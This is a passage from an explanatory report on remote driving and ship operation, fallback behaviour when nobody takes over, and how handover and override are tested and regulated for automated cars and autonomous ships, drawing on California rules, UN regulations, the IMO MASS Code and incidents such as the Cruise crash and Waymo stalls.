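California's rules on automated vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, cover two remote roles. A *remote driver* performs some or all of the driving task in real time. A *remote assistant* gives the vehicle information or advice, or revises its goals. Companies must train and certify both, and both must be able to immobilise the vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of cars.

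Everyone in either role needs a valid driving licence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the State Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines.

Putting a call like that one on hold for 53 minutes would now break the rules. In 2024, before the power cut, California's legislature required companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. Under the new rules, someone who understands the vehicle's situation must answer it within 30 seconds. That duty took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Local emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

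The 30-second limit applies to calls from people, not to requests from cars, so a company could meet it and still leave 900 robotaxis waiting at junctions. Companies will have to report each "immobilization", but the state defines this as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the vehicle or drives it, either in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an agent's answer and then drives itself away doesn't seem to count, so hundreds of long stops could go unreported in the next power cut.

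Germany regulates the two roles separately. Under a 2021 law, a driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off, but does not have to watch it constantly. The role resembles that of a Waymo agent, except that the law requires someone to fill it. Another regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

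The United States has no federal standard for either role. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office has also announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, for delays and for reporting. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

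### Operating a ship from shore

Remote ship operators, who work at control stations in a remote operations centre (ROC), may do the equivalent of remote driving for hours at a time. Delays of a quarter of a second matter much less to them than to remote drivers, because a ship at 15 knots moves about 2 m in that time and takes far longer to respond to its rudder. They have more reason to worry about losing the link altogether, or about missing information it does not carry, such as the vibration of an engine that is running badly.

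Under the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code, a centre should hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates, with a record of any restrictions and of the quality of the communication link. The ship carries a list of the centres approved to operate it, and changing that list can require a new survey. A company therefore should not transfer a ship to a centre just because it has staff available.

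Transferring command of a ship from one approved centre to another takes more care than changing the watch on a bridge, where both officers can see the same sea and instruments. A workable procedure might start with the first operator describing the traffic, the weather, any faults and which functions are autonomous. The second operator would check that her screens show live data from the right ship. The first would then offer control and the second would accept it. The ship would take commands only from the first centre until that acceptance, and only from the second centre afterwards. If the link dropped during the transfer, the first centre would keep command.

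This procedure prevents unintended transfers, like the one that moved the steering to another console on USS *John S. McCain*. But it fails if the first centre loses power, because nobody there can offer control. The second centre then needs a way to take command without the first one's consent, which creates a new opportunity for mistakes and intruders. One compromise is to allow such a takeover only after the ship itself has lost contact with the first centre for a set time, and to require two people at the second centre to confirm it.

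### One operator, several ships

Remote operation saves more money if one person can look after several ships. But the MASS Code (Part II, paragraph 6.4.2) gives the example of a centre approved to control a single ship, and says that adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

Each ship should have its own document setting the minimum staff at the centre. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, and every flag state that issued one of those documents has to approve the plan. Staffing should be sufficient for emergencies and fallback states as well as normal operation, because an operator who can easily watch four ships on a calm night may be unable to handle two that need attention at once.

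Suppose that each ship needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, at random moments (the figure is invented). With *n* ships, the chance that at least two need him at any given moment is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

This overlap grows much faster than the number of ships, from about 4 minutes a day with two ships to 20 minutes with four and about two hours with ten.

Many of these overlaps would be harmless. A ship often has several minutes to spare before it must act, so the operator can deal with the more urgent ship and slow the other. But the calculation assumes that calls for help are independent, an assumption that failed in San Francisco. Fog in a strait or a satellite failure could affect all of an operator's ships at once. A centre should therefore base the number of ships per operator on the worst shared event it expects to handle, or have other qualified people who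 can reach a desk in time.

Giving each operator a single ship may not be safest either. Someone who watches one ship cross an empty ocean has almost nothing to do, and Bainbridge expected attention to fail after half an hour in that situation. A second or third ship might keep the operator more alert, but it would also split his attention and make it easier to confuse one ship with another. The right number probably changes with the weather, the traffic and the phase of each voyage, so a fixed ratio of ships to operators would be too strict in mid-ocean and too lax near a port.

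### Training a remote ship operator

Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency set out one of the more detailed training schemes in its *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025), which divides the training into three phases.

| Phase | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Operational course | 40 hours of teaching, with practical or simulator exercises where appropriate |
| Experience in service | 120 hours of watchkeeping at a remote operations centre, over at least 15 days |
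| Management course | 40 hours of teaching, again with exercises |

Candidates must already hold a maritime certificate when they start. This partly addresses the worry that remote operations centres will hire people who have never stood a watch at sea, but it cannot stop operators' skills from fading once they work ashore. Candidates have five years to finish all three phases, and those who qualify at management level update their training every five years. Anyone who assesses a trainee in service needs at least 400 hours of experience as a remote operator. Such assessors may be hard to find at first, since few ships are operated remotely.

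In addition to the course, the operator's employer has to provide training on the particular centre and ship. The accidents on the *Commodore* and the *Matthew Flinders III*, whose captains had not practised with the backup, suggest that this training may be more important than the course.

Waymo's agents instead qualify separately for each type of request, practise on recordings of real events and recertify every six months. That suits a job made up of short, similar questions. A ship's operator has to follow one situation for hours and may have to take over the steering at any point. A trainee could complete the 120 hours without ever losing the link to a ship or finding that it does not respond to commands, so the British scheme also requires trainees to take part in the centre's drills.

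## What the system does when nobody takes over

When nobody answers a takeover request, or a fault leaves no time to make one, the system carries out a fallback, an action its designers chose in advance that is meant to make the failure survivable. The driver may have fainted, the ship's master may be asleep, or the link to the shore may be down. On the road the fallback ends in a stop, but a ship often has no safe place to stop.

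### Where a car can stop

In SAE International's terminology, a car's fallback ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. United Nations Regulation 157 also covers the "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings the car to that state. The car begins the manoeuvre after an unanswered takeover request or a severe failure.

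The regulation's examples of stopping places range from the car's own lane to the hard shoulder.

| Stopping place | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lane | Brake, and steer enough to stay in lane | Traffic hits it from behind |
| The slowest lane | Also see to the side and rear, and change lanes | The same, usually at lower speed |
| The hard shoulder, an emergency lane or the ground beside the road | Also find a space that is long and clear enough | A collision on the way there |

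A car needs more of its systems working to reach a safer stopping place, so the worst faults tend to leave it in the most dangerous places. For example, a car that has lost its rear sensors can still stop in its lane, but it cannot detect whether the next lane is free.

A car that stops in a fast lane at night becomes the kind of obstacle that the two BlueCruise Fords hit at over 70 mph. This is presumably why Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The car may change lanes only if doing so can be considered to minimise the risk to its occupants and other people. It must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins, but may move sooner if the hard shoulder is about to end. Its indicators replace the hazard lights while it moves over. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

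The car also needs a large enough gap behind it. Under the regulation's rules for an approaching vehicle, the gap at the start of the lane change works out as

gap = *r* × *b* + *r*² / 2*a* + *v* × *c*

Here *r* is how much faster the approaching vehicle is travelling, *b* is the time before it starts to brake, *a* is how hard it brakes, and *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes. The last term is the distance that must remain between them, equal to how far the car changing lanes travels in *c* seconds. If the sensors detect no approaching vehicle, the car must act as if one is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

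Suppose Anna faints in the fast lane of a road with a 130 km/h limit, and her car slows to 80 km/h before moving towards the slower lane. For an emergency manoeuvre, *a* is 3.7 m/s² and *c* is 0.5 seconds. With *b* at 0.4 seconds, the car must be able to detect traffic about 87 m behind it. An ordinary lane change would need 113 m, because the regulation assumes gentler braking and a longer final gap. If the car has already slowed to 40 km/h, even the emergency lane change needs 169 m, because traffic is catching up much faster. Slowing down makes a collision ahead less severe, but it also makes changing lanes harder, so a car with short-range rear sensors should move over early.

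Draft Regulation 185 uses a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition", for the end of a fallback. In May 2026 the drafters considered a proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with wording based on the new term. The change is sensible, because stopping can reduce one risk without minimising the total risk.

A month earlier, SAE International had commented on a weakness in the draft's reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a system that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that this did not cover a car that reached one in an unsafe place, or that came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The draft also did not define an unsafe place to stop. Under these rules, a manufacturer could count a car that stopped across a fire station's exit as a successful fallback.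 The final text may differ, because GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists late changes to the fallback requirements.

### How a ship falls back

In the MASS Code, a contingency plan comes after the degraded and fallback states. If the crewless container ship from the earlier example loses one radar but can carry on with its remaining equipment, it is in a degraded state. If it also loses its satellite link, and its envelope requires one in those waters, it should enter a fallback state (Part II, paragraph 8.4), such as holding its position with its thrusters. If the thrusters fail too, the ship has gone beyond its fallback state, and the company should activate a contingency plan (paragraph 8.5), which might mean sending a tug and warning nearby ships.

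The International Maritime Organization's chapter on system design describes a fallback state as continuing to operate "at a reduced performance level", so the ship does not have to stop. The "fallback response" covers entering the state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it, and designers should be able to test all three. They should also show that the state will not make things worse for the ship, people or the surrounding sea. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

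An intrusion or a fire, like a lost link, can put a ship into a fallback state. If an intruder compromises the remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, unless another control location can take over. After a fire in a compartment directly linked to its control, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state. A fire in any other single compartment should not force it into a fallback state.

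### Slow down, hold position, anchor or carry on?

Designers can choose among four basic responses. Slowing down gives people ashore more time, but the rudder becomes less effective as water flows past it more slowly. Holding position requires thrusters, power and reliable position data. An anchor needs none of these once it is down, but it works only in fairly shallow water with a seabed that holds it. Continuing on course keeps the ship steerable, but the ship must be able to detect and avoid other traffic.

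Imagine that the container ship loses its link three times on one voyage, with its engine and navigation system still working.

| Response | Mid-ocean | Traffic lane in a busy strait | Close to rocks, with the wind blowing ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Usually safe | Ships behind have to avoid it | May drift ashore |
| Hold position | Possible, but uses fuel for little benefit | Blocks the lane | Works while thrusters and power last |
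| Anchor | Too deep | Blocks the lane, and may damage a cable | Often good, if the anchor holds |
| Continue on course | Usually safe for hours | Often the best choice at first | Safe only if the course leads clear of land |

Whether a ship can safely slow down and wait when nobody takes over depends on where it is. In mid-ocean this would be fine, although the ship could not anchor, because the water may be 4,000 m deep and it carries only a few hundred metres of chain. In a strait, a ship following one nautical mile behind at 15 knots would reach a stopped ship in four minutes. Near rocks, waiting could wreck the ship, since one that drifts at 2 knots from three nautical miles out will run aground in an hour and a half.

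The choice also depends on what has failed. Continuing through the strait makes sense if the ship has lost only its link to shore, but it would be the worst response if the ship could no longer detect other vessels. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights so that others keep clear, but one that has only lost contact with the shore must still give way as usual, since the Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

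Under the Code, each ship's record should therefore list its fallback states, the conditions for entering them, any order in which the ship should use them, and how these differ between phases of the voyage. It should also be possible to activate the anchoring arrangements remotely or autonomously during a fallback.

### Three tests of the idea that stopping is safe

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the taxi. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

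Cruise later said that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was designed to pull out of traffic after one. The state suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

Normally the side of the road is a better place to stop than a traffic lane. Here the car should have stayed where it first stopped, and the harm came from its attempt to pull over. A human driver who had just hit somebody would be expected to stay put and look. Regulation 157 similarly requires lane keeping systems to follow national traffic rules after a collision that a competent and careful driver would have recognised. But such a rule helps only if the software correctly detects what the car has hit. A more cautious design would keep the car still after any impact until a person had checked the camera images,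 but it would block a lane after every minor bump.

In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in a single incident in 2026, almost certainly because of something they shared. Suppose, using invented figures, that each car in a fleet of 1,000 develops its own fault once every 1,000 hours and stands still for half an hour. An average of 0.5 cars would then be stationary at any moment, and 100 at once would practically never happen by chance.

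Stopping may still have been the right response for each Wuhan car on its own, since other drivers can steer round one stationary taxi and a tow truck can collect it. A safety analysis that considers one vehicle at a time will miss the risk that a hundred stopped taxis can block the roads the tow trucks need.

San Francisco had a similar problem during the power cut of December 2025, and the city held a hearing about it in March 2026. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports the testimony of Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management. Police officers had to help clear Waymos from at least four junctions by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Carroll called this untenable. Waymo said it had helped train 1,000 of the city's emergency workers, but Bilal Mahmood,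 a city supervisor, wanted the company to take on more of the work. The day before the hearing, a stationary Waymo in Austin had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, forcing it to reverse and take another route.

Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for a way to disengage the software and move its cars, and that it tries to keep such cases to a minimum. The request was reasonable, because an officer cannot wait for a remote agent while a car is blocking an ambulance. This arrangement also makes the company's fallback depend partly on public employees who have other duties in an emergency.

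The same thing happened on a larger scale on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power. The tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some robotaxis took three to four hours to remove. Waymo had set up a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) for the event that was supposed to manage its traffic.

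These delays matter to the case for stopping. Suppose that a stationary car does harm at a rate *h* for each minute it stays, and that it stays for *t* minutes. Driving on would carry a single expected harm of *k*. Stopping is better if

*h* × *t* < *k*

When *t* rises from 2 minutes to 3½ hours, the left side grows about a hundredfold, so a stop that would be right for two minutes can be dangerous or disruptive if it lasts all afternoon. The MASS Code's definition handles this better than one that ends when the vehicle stops, because it includes recovery.

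A defender of stopping could answer that *k* may be very large, because a car that can no longer detect what is around it might kill somebody if it drives on, while most blocked lanes only delay people. This is a good reason to keep the emergency stop, but a much weaker reason to stop a car that can still drive safely and is waiting for somebody to confirm what it should do.

On 8 July the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the main developers about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters or driven into emergency scenes, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). The mayor of San Francisco wants the state to require companies to show through testing that their cars can handle traffic surges and that the companies can quickly clear disabled cars. A city supervisor has proposed fines for cars that interfere with emergency work (ABC7 San Francisco,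 *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Fines would at least make companies pay for some of the harm that long stops do to other people.

### Failures that take the fallback with them

A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables several systems at once, including ones meant to back each other up. On the *Matthew Flinders III*, the autopilot and the hand steering failed together because both used the same sensor. The Cruise taxi had a subtler version of this problem. Its brakes and steering worked, but the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on an incorrect assessment of the collision.

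Suppose that the main system and its fallback each fail with probability *p* when needed, and that a share *β* of those failures comes from a cause that hits both. The chance that both fail is then roughly

*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the two are independent, both fail once in a million times. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 20,000 times, or about 50 times as often. Adding a third system with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. These invented figures show why a designer may gain more by removing a shared part than by adding another backup.

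Under Part II, paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code, measures against accidents should deal with both single failures and foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. The measures should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, with more layers for riskier operations.

Independence costs money, and it usually limits what the fallback can do.

| What the fallback shares with the main system | Remedy | Cost |
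|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Separate sensors of a different type | More hardware to buy, clean and calibrate |
| Power | A second battery or generator with its own wiring | Weight, space and regular testing |
| Software | A small program written by a separate team | A second development effort, and a simpler response |
| Network | A fallback that runs entirely on board | No outside help if the vehicle has misjudged the situation |

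A simple fallback program is easier to check, but it may only be able to brake in its lane. A program that can find a hard shoulder and pull onto it needs much of the main system's ability to interpret the road, so it may make the same mistakes. A car could carry both and use the simple one when the more capable one fails. Engineers would have to decide how the car detects that failure.

A monitor that detects faults also raises false alarms. If it wrongly stops a car once in 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day will make an average of three needless stops a day. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer needless stops but miss more real faults.

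Some causes that stop many cars at once lie outside any one vehicle. A company can send new software to a few cars first and wait before updating the others, so that a bad update stops ten cars instead of a thousand. When the update fixes a dangerous fault, such as driving into closed lanes, the delay leaves that fault in the other cars for longer. A company can also keep recovery crews near its busiest areas, though on 4 July the crews would have needed a way through the crowd.

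On a ship, much of the cost comes from equipment that may never be used. The Code calls for enough electrical power to sustain the fallback states, and for emergency towing gear that can be deployed remotely or automatically if there is no other way to deploy it quickly. Because a crewless ship has nobody aboard to free a jammed anchor, it needs either machinery reliable enough to work unattended or a tug close enough to arrive before the ship runs aground.

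## How handover and override are tested

A backup anchor or an override button may go unused for years and then fail the first time it is needed. Engineers use several methods to look for such failures in advance, but none of them covers everything.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How a handover could go wrong, before anyone builds the system | How often it will go wrong |
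| Computer simulation | How the software behaves in huge numbers of situations | Anything missing from the models of the road, sensors and driver |
| Driving or bridge simulator | How people respond, without risk to them | Real danger and long habit |
| Fault injection | What happens when a chosen part fails | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Track or sea trial | How the real vehicle responds | Rare events and most kinds of traffic |
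| Monitoring in service | What happens with ordinary users | A warning before anyone is at risk |

### Working through one hazard

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software delayed braking for one second because its engineers had designed it to. The International Maritime Organization lists STPA among the risk assessment methods for its MASS Code, which also covers hazards from unforeseen interactions between parts.

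The analysts first list the harms to avoid, then draw the control loop, showing who sends each command and what feedback the sender receives. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. In Anna's Level 3 car, one command is "release the steering to the driver".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system fails to give it | Anna pulls at the wheel to avoid a mattress that the sensors missed, and the system keeps steering |
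| The system gives it when it should not | The system lets go while she is looking at her phone |
| The timing or order is wrong | The system lets go before it sounds the warning |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The system fades out its steering so slowly that it works against her swerve |

Suppose the analysts choose the case in which the system lets go while Anna is looking at her phone.

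1. They look for reasons why the system might do this. The camera could mistake a phone at the top of the wheel for the road, as Ford's did in the investigators' test after the Philadelphia crash. The steering sensor could mistake her knee for a hand.
2. They ask why she might not put it right. She may not notice that the system has let go, or she may think the chime came from her phone.
3. They write a requirement, such as that the system must confirm both her gaze and her grip before it lets go, and must then make a sound that it uses for nothing else.
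4. They turn each cause into a test. Somebody sits in the car with a phone at the top of the wheel and a knee against the rim, and the system has to keep steering.

STPA does not produce a probability, and two teams using it may produce different lists. It mainly helps testers focus the later, more expensive tests on the cases most likely to matter.

### Simulation and deliberate faults

A simulation could repeat the phone case thousands of times with different speeds, light and traffic. But it would need a model of how Anna responds, and if that model is based on attentive drivers, the simulated handovers will go better than real ones. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. On ships, simulation may form part of the testing but "should not replace full-scale testing", according to the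 MASS Code.

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose. Testers could have unplugged the satellite antenna on the *Royal Majesty* in harbour to see whether the officers noticed. On the *Matthew Flinders III*, freezing the rudder sensor's reading for a minute at the quay would have shown that hand steering failed along with the autopilot. Both tests would have cost almost nothing. Under the MASS Code, a ship's test plan should consider faults, fallback states and "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing".

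Combinations of faults are harder to cover than single faults. A ship with 50 possible faults has 1,225 possible pairs of faults (50 × 49 / 2), and testing every pair in each of four phases of a voyage would take 4,900 tests. Engineers can use the hazard analysis to find the pairs that would disable both a system and its backup.

### Do people behave the same way in a simulator?

In a simulator, researchers can test how ordinary drivers respond to dangers such as a lorry across their lane without anyone getting hurt, but the drivers know they are in an experiment. A driver who gets five takeover requests in an hour will be ready for the sixth, unlike an owner whose car makes one request in 100 hours (both figures are invented). People tend to miss rare events, so tests with frequent requests probably overstate how well drivers would take over on the road.

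A simulated crash has no real consequences for the driver, so she may try a swerve that she would never risk on a motorway. An hour in a simulator is also too short for much complacency to develop.

A simulator has *absolute validity* if it gives the same figures as road tests, and *relative validity* if it ranks conditions in the same order. Relative validity is enough for choosing the better of two warning sounds, but setting a time budget in seconds requires absolute validity.

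The averages that Liang and colleagues compared cannot establish either, because many of the people on real roads were probably trained test drivers. A fair comparison would give the same drivers the same request at the same speed in the simulator and on the road. Researchers can do this for calm, planned handovers, but they cannot ethically do it for emergencies in which a slow response could kill, so simulator results are hardest to check for those emergencies.

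Researchers can reduce the effect of expectation by giving each participant a long, dull drive with a single unannounced takeover request near the end. Each person then provides only one takeover, so large samples are expensive.

### What 300 successes prove

Suppose that 300 people each take over once and nobody fails. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence comes from

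(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

With no failures in 300 trials, the experiment supports a failure rate below about 1 in 100. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A fleet that makes a million takeover requests a year could still have as many as 9,900 failures a year. If one participant had failed, it would have taken 473 trials to support the same limit.

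Supporting a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million takeovers without a failure. A laboratory with 100 simulators, each running one takeover every ten minutes day and night, would need seven months. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each issuing one takeover request a week, would reach the same number in 30 weeks, but the cars' owners would be the test subjects.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty people who each take over ten times provide weaker evidence than 300 people who each take over once, because a slow person tends to be slow every time. If the failures all happen in heavy rain at night, testers will not find them in 300 takeovers on dry afternoons. The old results may no longer apply after a software update that changes the takeover request.

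If the driver fails to take over, the car should stop by itself, so a failed takeover does not have to end in a crash. If drivers fail 1 time in 100 and this fallback independently fails 1 time in 1,000, both will fail 1 time in 100,000. But the 300 trials provide no evidence that the two failures are independent.

### From track tests to a safety case

Regulation 157 has separate annexes for functional and operational safety, track tests and tests on public roads, according to the contents list published by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the road rules. An appendix gives guidance on determining how difficult a track test is. Most of the regulation's requirements for handover and override are precise enough to check with a stopwatch, a force gauge and a cooperative driver. A tester could do it like this:

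| Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The warning steps up within 4 seconds | Ignore the request and time the signals |
| The car waits at least 10 seconds before starting to stop | Keep ignoring the request, with no severe failure present |
| A grip on the wheel is not enough by itself | Hold the wheel while looking down, and confirm that the system keeps steering |
| Harder braking by the driver overrides the system | Brake harder than the system and measure how quickly the car slows |
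| Steering overrides the system above a set force and duration | Turn the wheel with slightly less than the declared force, then slightly more |

A car that passes these tests does its part of the handover properly. The tests cannot show whether a driver absorbed in a film would do her part, because the person at the wheel during a test knows the handover is coming.

The UN's 2026 global technical regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing with a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

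The manufacturer of Anna's car might claim in its safety case that whenever the system gives up the driving task, either an attentive driver is in control or the car has stopped somewhere reasonably safe. Simulations could show that takeover requests come early enough, and a study with ordinary drivers could show how many respond in time. Track tests with deliberate faults could show that the car stops when nobody responds. Data from cars in service would then show whether customers respond more slowly than the people in the study. If they do, the manufacturer can see which part of its argument has failed and might, for example, give drivers more time to take over.

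The manufacturer writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence, so an authority without enough experts could approve a well-written case for a bad system. A fixed test is easier to apply equally to every company, but a manufacturer can tune its car to pass, and the test covers only the situations its designers foresaw.

Some work is under way to limit the differences between authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a table that sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, including for interactions with users and the credibility of simulations. At a January 2026 meeting, China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

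### Approving an autonomous ship

Under the MASS Code (II/6.1.6), a ship goes through five approval steps, which may overlap.

1. In preliminary design development, the company describes how the ship will operate and carries out a first, high-level risk assessment.
2. For preliminary design approval, it submits a fuller risk assessment, a test plan, and a summary of which tasks people and software will perform. The summary should allow the flag state's administration to evaluate the operators' workload.
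3. The company then carries out the tests, simulations and other checks in the plan.
4. For final approval, it links the results to the plan and proposes any inspections that the new systems will need.
5. During operation, it repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment if the original assumptions change.

A ship can start operating during the third step. Under II/5.5, the administration may issue provisional certificates to the ship and its remote operations centre (ROC) before the full-scale test. The individual systems must already have passed their own tests, and the administration must have accepted the results of any simulations. The certificates limit testing to a stated period and area. The tests should also have extra safeguards (II/6.4.3), such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For instance, a ship designed to sail with no one aboard could carry a crew.

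According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee noted uncertainty shortly before the Code's adoption over whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The final text gives this task to "the Administration", which in IMO's conventions means the flag state's government. A ship may therefore be tested in a coastal state's waters under a certificate issued by another government.

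Remote operators should be "actively involved" in validating the systems in realistic situations before certification (II/9.12.2). This matters because designers already know what every switch does. On the *Matthew Flinders III*, the three emergency toggles had no labels. An engineer demonstrating the steering would hardly have noticed this, but a newly arrived master might have asked about the toggles at once.

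The paragraph does not specify how many operators should take part or whether they should know in advance which fault is coming, so a test with one operator following a script could satisfy it. It also mentions only remote operators, although a master on board may have to override the people ashore. A stronger test would include both remote operators and a master on board, and at least one failure that none of them expects.

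In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis expects authorities to continue assessing each project for approval case by case. He says they will have to verify the remote operations centre, the data link and the people at both ends as well as the ship.

### A collision during a test

Testing can itself be dangerous, particularly when it requires switching off a safeguard. On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore during a test that required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off. A reduced crew was observing from a separate boat nearby. The rower jumped into the river moments before the impact, which destroyed the scull.

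Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reproduces the U.S. Coast Guard's findings on the collision. There were fewer observers than the plan required, and they did not stay attentive. The team also departed from the proposed location and procedures. The Coast Guard also listed the disabled anti-collision system as a contributing factor.

With that system off, avoiding other boats depended on the observers. As in Tempe, the company had switched off an automatic safeguard and was relying on fewer people to stay attentive. A safer test would have replaced the missing protection, perhaps with a closed stretch of water and a separate stop switch held by an observer. If the test allowed it, the anti-collision system could also have kept running in the background, able to stop the vessel but not steer it.

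The Coast Guard advised companies, on a voluntary basis, to review their training and consider a minimum number of observers. It also advised them to give the captain of the port, the local Coast Guard commander, a written plan that covers the vessel, area, schedule and safeguards. They should notify the Coast Guard before and after testing and report any change immediately, especially if they switch off collision avoidance.

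The vessel was far too small for the MASS Code to apply, but the Code's principle that a test plan should ensure testing introduces "no additional hazards" is still suitable. A test that disables a safeguard cannot meet this literally, so in practice the company has to show that something equally effective replaces the safeguard.

### Learning from ships in service

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to hold an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works before a mandatory one replaces it. The working group ran out of time to discuss the details, and the committee plans to return to them at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The group's draft instructions are to develop a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository,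 so what the phase will collect is still undecided.

Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea has proposed a three-stage process modelled on the one for ships' ballast water. Some delegations want to avoid overburdening operators with reporting.

In *IMO’s Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, an article for the industry body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh worries that most of the evidence will come from narrow, promotional trials. She wants each report to record where the ship was, its mode of operation, whether the voyage was a trial or commercial, where the people were and who was responsible. She also wants the reports to include near misses and failed transfers of control, and to let operators explain what made it hard to intervene. Leite Neves da Luz similarly argues that unsuccessful interventions may reveal more than routine voyages. He would test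 transfers between remote operations centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure.

The reports should also count successful handovers, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of handovers. The committee's report mentions a Japanese project running trials with four ships and two ROCs. If each ship had two handovers a day for a year (an invented rate), the project would record 2,920 handovers. If none failed, the results would support a failure rate below about 1 in 975. That is stronger evidence than any simulator study is likely to provide, but still limited for a world fleet. Pooling data from many countries would help if they all defined a failed handover in the same way.

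Companies have an obvious reason not to report failures that nobody else noticed. IMO could make reporting easier by keeping company names out of the published data, as confidential reporting schemes in aviation do. It could also ask ships to keep electronic records for longer. The MASS Code recommends at least 30 days (II/9.10.2), so a company that recognises a near miss six weeks later may already have lost the evidence.

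Several delegations thought it unrealistic to bring a mandatory code into force in 2032 and suggested 2036. The working group kept its target of adopting the code in 2030 but accepted that it may have to reconsider. A later date would provide more handovers to learn from, but it would also leave ships under voluntary rules for four more years.

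## Meaningful human control and responsibility

Tests can show that an override works, but they do not settle who should be held responsible for a crash when the person with the override barely knew what the vehicle was doing. Philosophers discuss this problem under the name *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted people, not software, to control decisions to use lethal force, but they had no agreed account of what that control consists of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one and suggested that it would also suit self-driving cars.

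### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons for acting differently and was the person's own. A phobia can stop someone from acting on a reason they accept, and brainwashing can make them act on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

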